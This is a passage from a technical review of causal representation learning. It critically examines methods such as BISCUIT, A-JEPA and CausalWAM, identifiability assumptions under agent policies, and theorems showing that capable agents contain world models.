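BISCUIT's match of 0.97 is far above the others, but the comparison is not very informative because the other methods couldn't reconstruct the images. They left out the cube and the colours of the fingertips. BISCUIT avoided this problem with its two-stage training, so its higher score may come from that training instead of the on-off assumption.

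BISCUIT was also less accurate about the targets than about the variables. The F1 scores for its switches were 0.93 to 0.97 for the three friction values, 0.72 for the cube, and 0.45 to 0.50 for the fingertips. Touches occur in about 5% of frames, so a switch that was always on would score about 0.10. Lippe and colleagues attribute most of the errors to switches sometimes coming on a frame too early. If a switch caught every touch, an F1 of 0.50 would mean that two thirds of its activations were false.

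### A kitchen controlled by clicks

The most realistic of the three environments is a kitchen from iTHOR, a simulator of household rooms. A robot stands still in front of a counter with an egg, a plate, a cabinet, a microwave, a toaster and a stove with four knobs. Of the 18 latent variables, six are position coordinates of the egg and the plate, and twelve are binary, such as whether the egg is cooked. At each step, a program picks a random action from those currently possible. For each action, the log contains only a point in the image, sampled from the pixels of the object acted on, as if a user had clicked on it.

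Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't apply here. Its two conditions involve derivatives with respect to each variable, which don't exist for variables with two values. It also requires distinct interaction patterns in every state, but the microwave can't be turned on while its door is open, so no available action affects its power in that state. This is the same problem as with the warehouse arm.

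BISCUIT nevertheless separated the microwave's door from its power, and both from the cabinet, the toaster and the four burners. The other methods reconstructed most of the picture well but mixed the variables, which makes this a fairer comparison than CausalWorld. They also missed the toaster, which changes only a few pixels when it is on. (The clicks are again two coordinates, so mechanism sparsity has the same handicap as with the tiles.)

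BISCUIT failed to separate the states of the egg and the plate, the only objects the robot can carry, and none of its switches responded to only one of them. Lippe and colleagues suspect that the two are too strongly correlated, because they can't occupy the same place and the robot can hold only one at a time. The average match of 0.96 hardly reflects this failure, since the egg and the plate are only two of the ten groups of variables averaged.

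Trying every possible click on a picture produces a map of the learned switches. The region where clicks affect the plate moves with the plate around the counter. When the microwave opens, the region for its door moves to the open door. The region for its power should then disappear, but a little of it remains because the training data contain no clicks there while the door is open.

### Producing a picture that cannot occur

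Separated variables should let us change one part of a scene without changing the rest. Lippe and colleagues tested this by encoding two pictures of the kitchen, copying the coordinates for the front-left burner and the microwave's power from the second picture to the first, and decoding the result. The new picture showed the burner on, the microwave off and a raw egg in the pan. In the simulator, an egg in the pan cooks at the instant the burner comes on, so the training data contain no such picture.

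This is a demanding test because the burner and the state of the egg are related in the data. If the burner's coordinate had also contained information about the egg, copying it could have made the egg appear cooked in the new image. The decoder also had to generate a combination that was absent from its training data. Other examples changed the toaster or the microwave door in the same way. However, these are selected pictures, and Lippe and colleagues don't give a success rate.

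### Four control tasks

Liu and colleagues tested their joint-embedding model, A-JEPA, on four control tasks with image observations. In TwoRoom, an agent moves around a floor plan. Reacher uses a two-joint arm. In PushT, a pusher moves a T-shaped block, and in OGB, a robot arm grips and moves a cube. Liu and colleagues trained the model on existing datasets for these tasks and combined every five elementary actions into one.

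Liu and colleagues compared A-JEPA with LeWM and PLDM, two other joint-embedding models, using the same image encoder and number of coordinates for all three. A-JEPA had the highest MCC on every task. The table gives A-JEPA's results from the runs in which they chose the number of coordinates. The last column shows how well the model predicts its own representation five steps ahead.

| Task | True variables scored | Learned coordinates | MCC | Prediction $R^2$ |
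|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 2 joint angles | 6 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| PushT | 5 for position and angle, 2 for the pusher's motion | 10 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| OGB | 3 for the gripper's position, 3 for the cube's, 1 for the gripper's opening | 14 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

OGB also gives the clearest example of a model keeping information about variables without separating them. Liu and colleagues trained a nonlinear decoder, with the true variables as labels, to predict the state from all of PLDM's coordinates together. The decoder reached an $R^2$ of 0.989, so PLDM had kept almost everything about the gripper and the cube. But PLDM's MCC was only 0.485, close to the 0.5 that results from spreading each of four independent variables evenly over four coordinates. PLDM would therefore have looked almost perfect on a test that only checks whether a decoder can predict the state.

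The MCC values for A-JEPA are harder to interpret than those from the synthetic systems. The theorem requires as many learned coordinates as latent variables, but these models have more, and each true variable can be matched with any of them. In TwoRoom, there are ten coordinates to match with the agent's two position variables. Suppose each coordinate followed the agent's position along a different direction, with the directions 18 degrees apart. All ten could mix the horizontal and vertical positions, yet the closest match for each axis would be at most 9 degrees off, giving an MCC of about 0.99. The two baselines have the same advantage, but Liu and colleagues chose the number of coordinates using A-JEPA's MCC and prediction scores, and MCC couldn't be used for this choice outside a simulator.

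The MCC of 0.62 on PushT is better than it looks, because two of the seven variables are the pusher's movements between the current frame and the next, and the encoder sees only the current frame. If these movements were unrelated to the current positions, a model that recovered the other five variables perfectly would score only about 0.71. PushT also violates the assumption that actions vary every mechanism in every state, because the pusher can't affect the block when it is too far away to touch it.

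On Reacher, a single coordinate can't represent a full rotation without a jump. Liu and colleagues therefore compare each coordinate with the best weighted sum of the angle's sine and cosine. A coordinate equal to the cosine would score 1, even though it has the same value for equal turns to the left and right.

Liu and colleagues also changed individual coordinates of the Reacher model and decoded its prediction for the next step. In a version that learns which coordinates influence each other, coordinate 0 matched the inner joint (score about 0.80) and coordinate 3 the outer joint (about 0.89). This version learned that coordinate 0 influences coordinate 3. Changing coordinate 0 moved both parts of the arm, while changing coordinate 3 moved mainly the outer part. Liu and colleagues see this as support for the learned direction of influence.

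But the model allows arrows only from lower-numbered to higher-numbered coordinates, so the reverse arrow was impossible. If the joints had been assigned to these two coordinates by chance, the arrow would have pointed the expected way half the time. The pictures are inconclusive too, because turning the inner joint of any two-part arm also moves the outer part, even if the angle of the outer joint stays the same.

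### Predictions for unfamiliar robots

Liu and colleagues used RoboNet, a collection of recordings from several types of physical robot. They trained the models on three types (Baxter, Kuka and WidowX) and tested them on two others (Franka and Sawyer) without further training. Each model predicted its representation up to 20 steps ahead from one encoded image and a list of actions. The table gives the $R^2$ at the last step, averaged over three training runs. A negative value means the predictions were worse than always guessing the average.

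| Method | Franka | Sawyer |
|---|---|---|
| A-JEPA | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| LeWM | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| PLDM | −8.7 | −13.3 |

These scores measure how well a model's predictions match its own encodings of the later images. The calculation doesn't use the true positions of the robots and objects. Rotating all of a model's coordinates together with its predictions wouldn't change the total squared error, so the test can't detect mixing.

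It can't show that a model has kept the important information, either. Suppose an encoder captured only the background, which differs between recordings but stays the same within each one. Predicting no change would then give an $R^2$ of 1 at every horizon, although the representation would contain nothing about the robot. There is no evidence that A-JEPA does this. But each method is scored on its own representation, so the differences in the table could reflect what information the encoders keep as well as how accurately the models predict motion.

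The result shows that A-JEPA's predictions stay stable on robots it was not trained on, which is useful in itself. Testing recovery on the same recordings would require comparing the learned coordinates with measured joint angles or object positions.

### A light tunnel with known settings

In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Juan Gamella, Simon Bing and Jakob Runge describe a physical test they built in which the true variables are known. The device is a closed tunnel with a coloured lamp at one end and a camera at the other. Light passes through two polarisers, filters that block more or less of it depending on their angles. A computer sets the five latent variables to recover: the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two polarisers. Other sensors measure the light, the lamp's current and the polarisers' angles.

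Because the researchers choose the inputs, they can use whatever distribution and causal links a method requires. The camera and sensors are therefore the only real-world part of the test. Success would provide no evidence about whether natural variables follow the assumed mechanisms, but failure on such a simple device suggests that the method may also fail on more complex ones.

The images are simple by the standards of the field. Except where the image is overexposed, pixel brightness is roughly proportional to the lamp settings, and the polarisers multiply it by a factor that depends on $\cos^2(\theta_1 - \theta_2)$. Different inputs produce different images, and a network trained with labels recovers all five inputs. But unlike most simulators, the tunnel has noise from the flickering lamp and the sensors, and the amount of noise behind the polarisers depends on their angles.

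Gamella, Bing and Runge tested three methods, each from a different branch of the field. They also repeated every test with a noise-free simulator of the tunnel to find out whether the real images caused the poor results.

The first method, contrastive causal representation learning, uses one set of images without interventions and a separate set for an intervention on each variable. With 60,000 images in total, its MCC was 0.89 on the simulated images but only 0.29 on the real ones. The researchers attribute the lower score to noise, because the method assumes that the image is an exact function of the latent variables. They suggest that noise may make the effect of an intervention hard to detect. The five training runs on the real images also produced very different causal graphs, so someone who compared the runs would have noticed the problem without knowing the true variables.

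The second method looks for variables that two kinds of measurement share. It recovered the lamp's colours from the camera and the light sensors, but failed to recover a polariser's angle from the camera and an angle sensor. This is surprising, because the sensor's reading is almost the angle itself. The part of the model that processes the sensor reading worked, but the part that processes the image didn't capture the angle. The results were similar on simulated images, so noise can't be the main cause.

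One possible reason is that, according to the formula for the polarisers, turning both by the same amount leaves the brightness unchanged, so only faint reflections around the edge of the image reveal the change. The observation function is invertible, as the theorems require, but an invertible function can still encode a variable in only a few pixels. The toaster in the simulated kitchen posed the same problem. Gamella, Bing and Runge also suspect that the way the image encodes the angles is responsible, but they present this as a guess made after seeing the results.

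CITRIS, the third method, comes closest to learning from an agent's actions. At each time step, a random intervention changed one input or none, and the log recorded which input, if any, it changed. The average $R^2$ between the true variables and their assigned coordinates was 0.09 on real images and 0.12 on simulated ones; a perfect model would score 1 on both. Coordinates assigned to the wrong variable, or to none, reached $R^2$ values above 0.6.

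Gamella, Bing and Runge could not find the cause of the poor results, even though they had searched many training settings, reproduced earlier synthetic results and kept to the method's assumptions about the latent variables. They point out that CITRIS has many interacting parts and that a failure in one may disrupt the others. They also left out a selection step from the original experiments because it requires the true variables, which a user wouldn't have. For both CITRIS and the method with several sensors, they can't rule out that a different network architecture or more data would have helped.

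BISCUIT and mechanism sparsity were not among the three methods tested, so the tunnel results are not direct evidence against them. The researchers used the version of CITRIS that learns to reconstruct images and separate causal variables at the same time. Lippe and colleagues trained BISCUIT in two stages for the cube and the kitchen, and training CITRIS that way might change its results on the tunnel's images.

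After discussions with Francesco Locatello and colleagues, Gamella, Bing and Runge published corrections to the paper. These mainly clarify why different inputs produce different images, and also fix a wrong statement about the score for the method with several sensors.

### Giving the variables to a planner

Even imperfectly separated variables may be useful for planning. In *Language Agents Meet Causality*, Gkountouras, Lindemann and colleagues (2024) connected BISCUIT to a language model. They tested the combination in the iTHOR kitchen and in a grid world with cars, traffic lights and obstacles, where things can change without the agent acting.

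The language model proposes an action in words, and BISCUIT's transition model predicts the next latent state. BISCUIT learns without labels, but translating this state into named quantities, such as the position of the blue car, requires a small network trained on labelled images. Fixed rules turn those quantities into a sentence for the language model, which can then propose the next action. Repeating these steps lets the language model try out several plans before acting.

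Gkountouras and colleagues found that the combined system planned better than language models alone, especially for long plans. The combined system supplements a language model's general knowledge of kitchens and traffic with a learned simulator trained on the specific environment.

This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of separating the variables, because an equally accurate simulator whose coordinates mix them might help just as much. With labelled images, the network that produces the named quantities could undo some of the mixing by combining several coordinates. The actions also came with descriptions such as "you moved the blue car", which practically name the target. That may be why the descriptions made learning more efficient when data were scarce. On their project page, Gkountouras and colleagues list more complex environments and independence from labelled variables as goals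 for future work.

Two other projects start with variables that are already separate and test what causal structure adds. In *SPARTAN*, Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2024) trained a model that receives a representation of each object and learns which objects influence one another at each moment. The graph of these influences changes with the situation, so two billiard balls are connected only when they are about to collide. The warehouse arm would need this kind of graph. When the rules of the environment changed, the model adapted from fewer examples than earlier object-based models.

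Song and Cai (2026), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, studied language agents whose environment consists of named modules, such as payment and shipping in an online shop. Their method, CausalCompose, uses the agent's actions to build a graph of which modules affect which others. It uses the graph to predict the effects of a proposed action and to reject actions whose prerequisites are missing. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and in two customer-service domains of τ-bench.

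| Information given to the agent | ALFWorld | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world model | 41.8 | 38.1 | 18.2 |
| Model of past sequences | 37.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| True causal graph | 42.5 | 52.4 | 23.8 |
| CausalCompose | 49.6 | 54.9 | 39.1 |

CausalCompose did best in all three, but the true graph alone didn't reliably help. In ALFWorld, an agent given the true graph solved only one more of the 134 tasks than an agent without any world model, and in the airline domain it did worse than an agent using the model of past sequences. The agent also has to use the graph at the right moment. In a separate test on τ-bench, Song and Cai gave an agent the true graph and raised its success rate from 45% to 75% by highlighting its current goal, without changing the graph.

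## Whether trained agents in realistic environments meet the assumptions

In most of the experiments so far, a program chose the actions at random. A trained agent usually chooses its actions because of what it has just observed. This doesn't by itself distort the learned mechanisms. Suppose an agent takes action $a$ in state $z$ with probability $\pi(a \mid z)$. The probability of an action together with the next state $z'$ is

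$$p(a, z' \mid z) = \pi(a \mid z)\; p(z' \mid z, a).$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the term for the policy doesn't contain the mechanisms. So the true mechanisms remain the best fit under any policy that depends only on the state the model represents. An agent that brakes near the tree produces many records of braking there, and these are representative of what braking does in that state. The policy affects only how many records there are for each combination of state and action.

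A trained agent's data may contain no examples of some combinations of state and action. Overlap requires the agent to take different actions in the same state often enough for us to compare their effects. A deterministic policy violates this condition completely because it always takes the same action in a given state.

### One action per state

Suppose the robot's position follows $z' = 0.9z + a + \varepsilon$, and a controller steers it back towards the middle with $a = -0.5z$. Substituting the action gives

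$$z' = 0.4z + \varepsilon.$$

The action's effect can't be separated from the state's own dynamics. More generally, if $z' = \alpha z + \beta a + \varepsilon$ and $a = -kz$, the log determines only $\alpha - k\beta$. Suppose $k = 0.5$ and the true values are $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 1$. The log is fit equally well by $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 0$, where torque does nothing and the robot rolls back by itself, and by $\alpha = 1.4$ and $\beta = 2$, where torque has twice its true effect.

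This defeats the sparsity argument, because a model with no arrow from the torque fits the entire log. A search for the fewest arrows will select that model, and the torque then no longer isolates the robot. The theorems of Lachapelle and colleagues don't cover such a log, because they require a perfect fit for every sequence of actions. The theory doesn't model the policy, so it can't be used to measure how far a particular log is from meeting that requirement.

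A controller that chases the ball, with $a = 0.5(z_B - z_R)$, causes a similar confusion. A model can leave out the torque and instead include a causal arrow from the ball to the robot, and its predictions will still be correct until the controller changes.

The theorems about on-off and varied effects also need several actions in each state. Under Liu and colleagues' Assumption 3.2, for example, an agent that uses three actions per state provides enough variation for only one latent variable. Hyvärinen and colleagues' theorem can also use differences between previous states. If the policy is deterministic, those differences might still separate the variables, but the actions would add no information and their effects would remain unknown.

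Some randomness in the controller's actions restores overlap, but the precision of the estimate depends on how much there is. Suppose the controller uses $a = -0.5z + \eta$, where $\eta$ is random with standard deviation $\tau$. If the noise in the robot's position has standard deviation $\sigma$, linear regression on $n$ steps estimates the effect of torque with a standard error of about $\sigma/(\tau\sqrt n)$. For $\sigma = 1$ and 10,000 steps, the error is 0.01 if $\tau = 1$, but 1 if $\tau = 0.01$, which is as large as the effect. An agent with a tenth of the $\tau$ needs a hundred times as many steps to reach the same error.

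### Causes of the action that the model doesn't contain

The argument that the policy causes no bias fails if something outside the modelled state influences both the action and the outcome. For example, suppose a fair coin $u$ sets both, so that $a = u$ and $y = u$. The action has no effect on $y$, but in the log $y = 1$ follows $a = 1$ every time, so a model fitted to the log predicts $y = 1$ with certainty when $a = 1$. If someone forces $a = 1$, the probability of $y = 1$ is one half, and more data of the same kind won't correct the model's prediction.

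In the robot scene, the coin could correspond to a person just outside the camera's view who sometimes kicks the ball. If the operator presses a button on seeing the person's leg move, the button will appear to move the ball in the logged data. Liu and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the random disturbances are independent of the previous state and the action.

Adding random actions doesn't solve this problem unless the log marks them. Suppose the operator follows the coin 90% of the time and picks an action at random otherwise. Both actions now occur with both values of the coin, but $y = 1$ in 95% of the cases where $a = 1$ and in 5% of the cases where $a = 0$. The correct figure is 50% for both actions. If the log marks the random steps, we can get the right answer by using only those steps.

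Such hidden causes are likely whenever the agent has more information than the model. For example, a robot with memory may drive around a ball that is now hidden behind the tree. If the encoder receives only the current frame, which doesn't show the ball, then the ball is a hidden cause of both the robot's actions and what happens near the tree.

### The Reacher comparison

Klindt and colleagues compared data from a trained agent with data from the distribution their theorem assumes. They used Reacher, the two-joint arm, and trained the same kind of encoder on two sets of image pairs. For the first set, they drew the joint angles from a Gaussian distribution and let both angles change at the same rate. For the second, they took 100,000 pairs of angles from 10,000 episodes of an agent trained to reach targets, and re-rendered the images with the target in a fixed place.

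They scored the encoders with linear regression in both directions, predicting the learned coordinates from the true angles and the true angles from the learned coordinates. The table gives $R^2$ on new images.

| Training pairs | Learned coordinates from angles | Shoulder angle from learned coordinates | Wrist angle from learned coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, correlation 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 on average | 0.95 on average |
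| Agent, 1 frame apart | −0.39 | 0.71 | −0.03 |
| Agent, 8 frames apart | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Agent, 64 frames apart | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

With the agent's data, the first score never exceeded 0.50, so the linear recovery predicted by the theorem failed. The best encoder still kept much of the information about both angles.

The failure also affected planning. Klindt and colleagues drew straight lines between start and goal images in the learned coordinates and looked up the nearest known image at each point. The resulting paths were about as direct as paths planned with the true angles when the encoder was trained on Gaussian data, but longer when it was trained on the agent's data.

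The cause of the failure is less clear. The agent's joint angles were not Gaussian, the two joints changed at different rates, and in 13.6% of cases the shoulder turned past half a revolution, where its angle wraps round. Klindt and colleagues also tested every encoder on Gaussian images, so the encoders trained on the agent's data had to process poses the agent may rarely have taken. The comparison shows that it matters which states an agent visits. Because the objective doesn't use actions, however, the comparison doesn't test whether recording the agent's actions would have helped, or how much those actions overlapped.

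### Random exploration as a remedy

Klindt and colleagues recommend collecting data with exploration that resembles a random walk of equal strength in every direction. They didn't test this, because they generated their Gaussian data by setting the joint angles directly rather than by having an agent act. BISCUIT's successes in simulated scenes all came from random actions, but none of the experiments described so far compares random and goal-directed actions while holding everything else constant.

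Random actions also explore slowly. A random walk needs on the order of $d^2$ steps to travel a distance of $d$ steps, so a robot that moves at random may take 10,000 steps to reach a ball 100 steps away. A log of random torque could therefore contain very few collisions. A trained agent reaches the ball quickly but then always does the same thing. To get both benefits, one could let the trained agent act normally but replace its action with a random one at randomly chosen, marked steps. This would provide overlap in the states that matter for the task, and the actions at the marked steps would have no hidden causes. But it wouldn't make the states Gaussian, so it wouldn't meet the assumptions of Klindt and colleagues' theorem.

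### The other assumptions

The table lists the remaining assumptions. Not every theorem makes all of them.

| Assumption | Common violation | Known consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Each image determines the state | hidden objects, speed | the largest measured loss of accuracy in Liu and colleagues' simulations |
| No effects within a time step | contact between two frames | mixed variables can fit perfectly |
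| Few targets per action | an arm that can carry any object | the action-effect graph becomes dense and permits mixing |
| Enough distinct actions | objects out of reach | less accurate recovery in the same simulations |
| Known number of variables | cluttered or changing scenes | with too few coordinates, information is lost |
| Continuous variables | doors, switches | the theorems don't apply, though BISCUIT separated most of the kitchen's switches |
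| Actions reach every variable | lighting, other people | untouched variables may stay mixed |

Fixing one violation can cause another. For example, a single image of a moving ball doesn't show its velocity. We could give the encoder two successive frames and add the velocity $v^t = p^t - p^{t-1}$ to the latent state, where $p^t$ is the ball's position. But given the previous state, the new position determines the new velocity and vice versa, which violates the assumption that there are no effects within a time step. It is better to keep only the positions and let each mechanism depend on several earlier states. The theorems of Lachapelle and colleagues allow this, but those for BISCUIT and for Liu and colleagues' method assume that the next state depends only on the last state and action.

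Solid objects violate the assumption that their next positions are independent given the past, and no camera can fix this. Under that assumption, if the robot and the ball could each end up at position 3, both could end up there together, which is impossible for real objects. The violation hardly matters when they are far apart, but it becomes serious when they touch, which is also when the robot's actions affect the ball.

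A faster camera leaves less time for effects to occur between frames, but successive frames then differ very little, which makes Klindt and colleagues' bound on the error from imperfect training too large to be useful. With an excess loss of 0.01, raising the correlation between successive values from 0.9 to 0.999 raises the bound from about 0.06 to about 30. Similarly, in the Reacher results, frames one step apart had correlations of at least 0.999 and gave almost no information about the wrist, while frames eight steps apart gave the best overall results.

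The number of variables may be easier to find. Klindt and colleagues generated data from eight Gaussian variables and changed the number $M$ of learned coordinates. With fewer than eight, the encoder recovered about $M/8$ of the variation in the true variables. With more than eight, recovery stayed high. They then computed the participation ratio,

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

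where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances of the representation along its principal directions. If all $M$ variances are equal, the ratio is $M$. In their experiments it equalled $M$ up to the true number of variables and fell below $M$ as soon as there was one coordinate too many. A user could therefore add coordinates until the ratio falls behind, without knowing the true variables. This worked in two synthetic settings with independent Gaussian variables. In one of them, the extra coordinates didn't stay empty but filled up with nonlinear functions of the true variables.

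### Videos without recorded actions

Recording an agent's own actions is easy, but most existing video has no action log. In *Learning to Act without Actions* (2023), Schmidt and Jiang proposed inferring the missing actions by training two networks together. The first receives two successive frames and outputs a label, called a latent action. The second predicts the later frame from the earlier one and the label. If the label can carry only a little information, encoding the agent's action is an efficient way to improve the prediction. But Schmidt and Jiang noted that the same label could stand for different actions in different states.

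*On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (Lachapelle, 2025) shows when this can't happen. Each action should have a single label that means the same thing in every state, and different actions should have different labels. Without further restrictions, the method can easily fail in two ways. The label can contain the whole next frame, or, if the policy is deterministic, the second network can predict the next frame from the current one without using the label, which is the problem of $a = -kz$ again.

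Lachapelle proves that an idealised version of the method finds correct labels if the following conditions hold:

- There are finitely many actions, and at least as many possible labels.
- The next frame is a continuous function of the current frame and the action, with no randomness.
- Different actions always lead to different next frames.
- The states in which the agent takes a given action form one connected region.
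- The regions of any two actions share at least one state.

The objective also penalises uncertainty about the label. A discrete label can't change gradually, so it must stay the same throughout a connected region. If two actions had the same label, the second network would have to predict two different frames in a state their regions share.

This requires much less overlap than the earlier theorems, because two regions may share only their border. Suppose the agent always goes right on the left half of a room and left on the right half. The regions meet in the middle, so the conditions can hold even though the policy is deterministic. The proof then works because a continuous prediction can't jump at the border. But a neural network can approximate a jump with a very steep slope and make almost no error, so in practice its predictions might still not depend on the label.

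No system satisfies the assumptions of both theorems needed to recover the actions this way and then use them to recover the latent variables. Lachapelle's theorem assumes that there is no randomness, while the sparsity theorem for buttons assumes that every variable moves with some randomness. The arbitrary numbering of the labels would not be a problem, since the sparsity theorem doesn't require knowing what each button does.

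*Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (Schur, 2026) allows random outcomes. In its example, a video shows a television changing channels, and we can't tell whether someone is using a remote or the television is faulty. If the channel changes more often for some viewers than for others, and viewers can affect the television only through the remote, then the difference must come from their actions.

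Schur proves that the actions and their effects can be recovered, up to the numbering of the actions, if the people or agents who produced the data vary enough in their behavior. The data must record who produced each sequence, and the number of actions must be known. The variety condition is demanding because, in every state, each action must have someone who never takes it there. With only two actions, one person must always take the first in a given state and another must always take the second.

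Suppose the channel changes in 10% of steps for Ann and 60% for Ben. Perhaps Ann never presses the button and Ben always does, and the channel changes 60% of the time when the button is pressed and 10% of the time when it isn't. Or perhaps the channel changes every time the button is pressed and never otherwise, and Ann presses it in 10% of steps and Ben in 60%. Both explanations fit, and Schur's method chooses the first because the effects of pressing and not pressing differ less in it. That choice is correct only if Ann really never presses the button and Ben always does.

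Trained agents could provide this kind of variety, since different agents, or one agent at different stages of training, can act in the same environment. Several deterministic policies that take different actions in every state could be ideal, though a single one would be useless here.

### Finding the causes of actions

The methods so far use actions to find out what the actions affect. *CausalWAM* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for the latent variables that cause the actions. It studies world action models, which predict how a scene will change and generate a robot's actions. When a robot stacks one block on another, its movements depend on the positions of the blocks and on what the gripper is holding, but a model that predicts images also has to represent irrelevant details such as the tablecloth. Such a model can fit human demonstrations perfectly while using information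 about the tablecloth to choose its actions.

Cheng and colleagues write each step as

$$x = f(z), \qquad a = \pi(z, \eta),$$

where $f$ is smooth and invertible and $\eta$ is noise. They count the arrows from latent variables to the components of the action, such as the speeds of the different joints. The learned model must fit the demonstrations and have no more of these arrows than the true model. They prove that the coordinates it uses to choose actions are then an invertible function of the true causes and contain nothing else. This holds even if the tablecloth is correlated with the positions of the blocks. The proof treats each time step separately, so it needs no assumptions about how the scene changes.

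The theorem recovers the causes partially, as a group. Suppose the action has two components that both depend on the positions of the robot and the ball. Replacing the two positions with two mixtures of them still leaves four arrows in the model, so the limit on arrows can't rule out the mixtures.

The causes' influence on the action must also vary enough from state to state, similar to the sufficient influence assumption in the sparsity theorems. A controller that chases the ball with $a = k(z_B - z_R)$ doesn't meet this requirement, because the two positions always have equal and opposite influence. A sparse model would represent the gap between them instead of the separate positions, since the gap needs only one arrow to the action rather than two.

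This approach requires the agent's actions to depend on the state, which is the opposite of what most of the other methods require. The theorem would be useless if the actions were random, because they would have no causes in the scene. The policy can be deterministic, as long as its actions depend on the state in a sufficiently varied way. The log of a skilled, consistent agent may therefore be a good source of information about why it takes its actions, even if it is a poor one about what they do.

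Cheng and colleagues tested the idea on robots by adding a pathway to Cosmos 3, a world action model from NVIDIA. The pathway selects a few parts of the image and the task description and passes them to the part of the model that generates actions. Success rates improved overall in two simulated benchmarks, RoboCasa365 and LIBERO, and on a real Franka robot arm. In most of the frames they visualised, the pathway focused on the object being moved and its destination.

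These results suggest that the pathway helps in practice, but they are weak evidence for the separation that the theorem describes. The sparsity penalty applies to tokens (pieces of the input), and a single token may contain information about several latent variables. The standard version of the system also keeps the original, unrestricted pathway, so its actions can still depend on the tablecloth.

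### What an agent's own network contains

All these results concern a model that a researcher fits to a log. The agent that produced the log has its own neural network, and the theorems don't apply to its hidden layers unless its training meets their conditions. Training on reward alone usually doesn't. Suppose a hidden layer contains the vector $h$ and the next step computes $Wh$ from it. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

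$$Wh = (WQ^{-1})(Qh).$$

A network with $Qh$ in place of $h$ can therefore choose the same actions and earn the same reward, even though every coordinate of $Qh$ may mix information about the robot and the ball.

Agents that plan with a learned world model are an exception. If such an agent trains its encoder with an objective such as Liu and colleagues', the encoder is a fitted model in the sense of their theorem. The agent's experience must still meet the assumptions, but its actions may become less varied as it improves.

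A separate group of theorems shows that capable agents must have learned a lot about their environments, however they were trained. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes a good decision after any of a large set of changes to its environment. They prove that, in almost all decision problems of the kind they study, the agent's choices determine an approximate causal model of everything that affects its success. The model is exact if the agent always chooses optimally.

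The proof works by choosing at random between two interventions and finding the probability at which the agent switches its decision. For example, suppose an agent bets on whether $Y$ will be 0 or 1, and we want to know the probability $\theta$ that $Y = 1$ when someone sets $X = 1$. We tell the agent that someone will set $X = 1$ with probability $p$, and will otherwise set $Y = 0$. The probability that $Y = 1$ is then $p\theta$, so the best bet changes when $p\theta = \tfrac12$. If the agent switches its bet at $p = 0.625$, we can infer from its bets alone that $\theta = 0.8$.

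The theorem takes the variables as given, because the researcher must be able to describe changes to each of them. It also covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as diagnoses and predictions. It doesn't cover a robot that moves objects, although Richens and Everitt expect that the result can be extended.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that do act on their environments. The environment has finitely many states, the agent observes them fully, and it can pursue goals of up to $n$ steps. To estimate the probability $P$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, we ask the agent to try the action many times and to commit at the start to either at most $k$ successes or more than $k$. If the agent has 100 attempts and, as we raise $k$, switches from "more than $k$" to "at most $k$" at around $k = 30$, it behaves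 as if $P$ is about 0.3.

Richens and colleagues prove that such questions recover every transition probability with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}},$$

where $\delta$ measures how far the agent's success rate may fall below the best possible one. For $P = 0.5$ and $n = 201$, the error is at most 0.05 for a perfect agent and 0.07 for one that succeeds half as often. In a test with 20 states and 5 actions, the method worked well even though the agents failed completely at some goals. For agents that care only about the very next state, however, Richens and colleagues prove that no method can recover the transition probabilities from their choices.

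Two later papers relax the conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partially observable and stochastic environments, and to less general agents. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) allows random policies and requires good performance only on average. Nayebi also proves that if the agent can't observe the full state, its memory must distinguish between histories that lead to sufficiently different predictions.

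None of these results implies that the agent has separate internal variables for the robot and the ball. If the robot and the ball can each be on the left or the right, the world has four states, and a complete table of the transition probabilities between them is a perfect world model in Richens and colleagues' sense. We can describe these states by the robot's side and the ball's side, or by the robot's side and whether the ball is on the same side. The table is the same either way, so recovering it doesn't show which description the agent uses, if it uses either. Richens and colleagues also point out that the table doesn't determine whether one variable influences another at the same moment.

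The methods recover the table by querying the agent, without looking inside its network. This proves that the network contains the information in some form, but it doesn't show where the information is or whether the agent plans with it. Nayebi's result about internal representations has the same limit. Under certain conditions, two sufficiently good agents must represent the same relevant distinctions, but their representations can differ by an invertible recoding, which can mix all the variables. Nayebi also proves a kind of modularity, but only if the tasks used to test the agent already fall into separate blocks.

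To find out how a particular network represents its environment, researchers have to examine its activations. Richens and Everitt describe a study of a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. A linear function could read the state of the board from the model's activations. When researchers edited the activations to represent a different board, the model's predictions changed to match, which is strong evidence that the model uses this information. But the researchers chose the variables themselves, by looking for the squares of the board, and a linear function can combine many mixed coordinates to read a single square.
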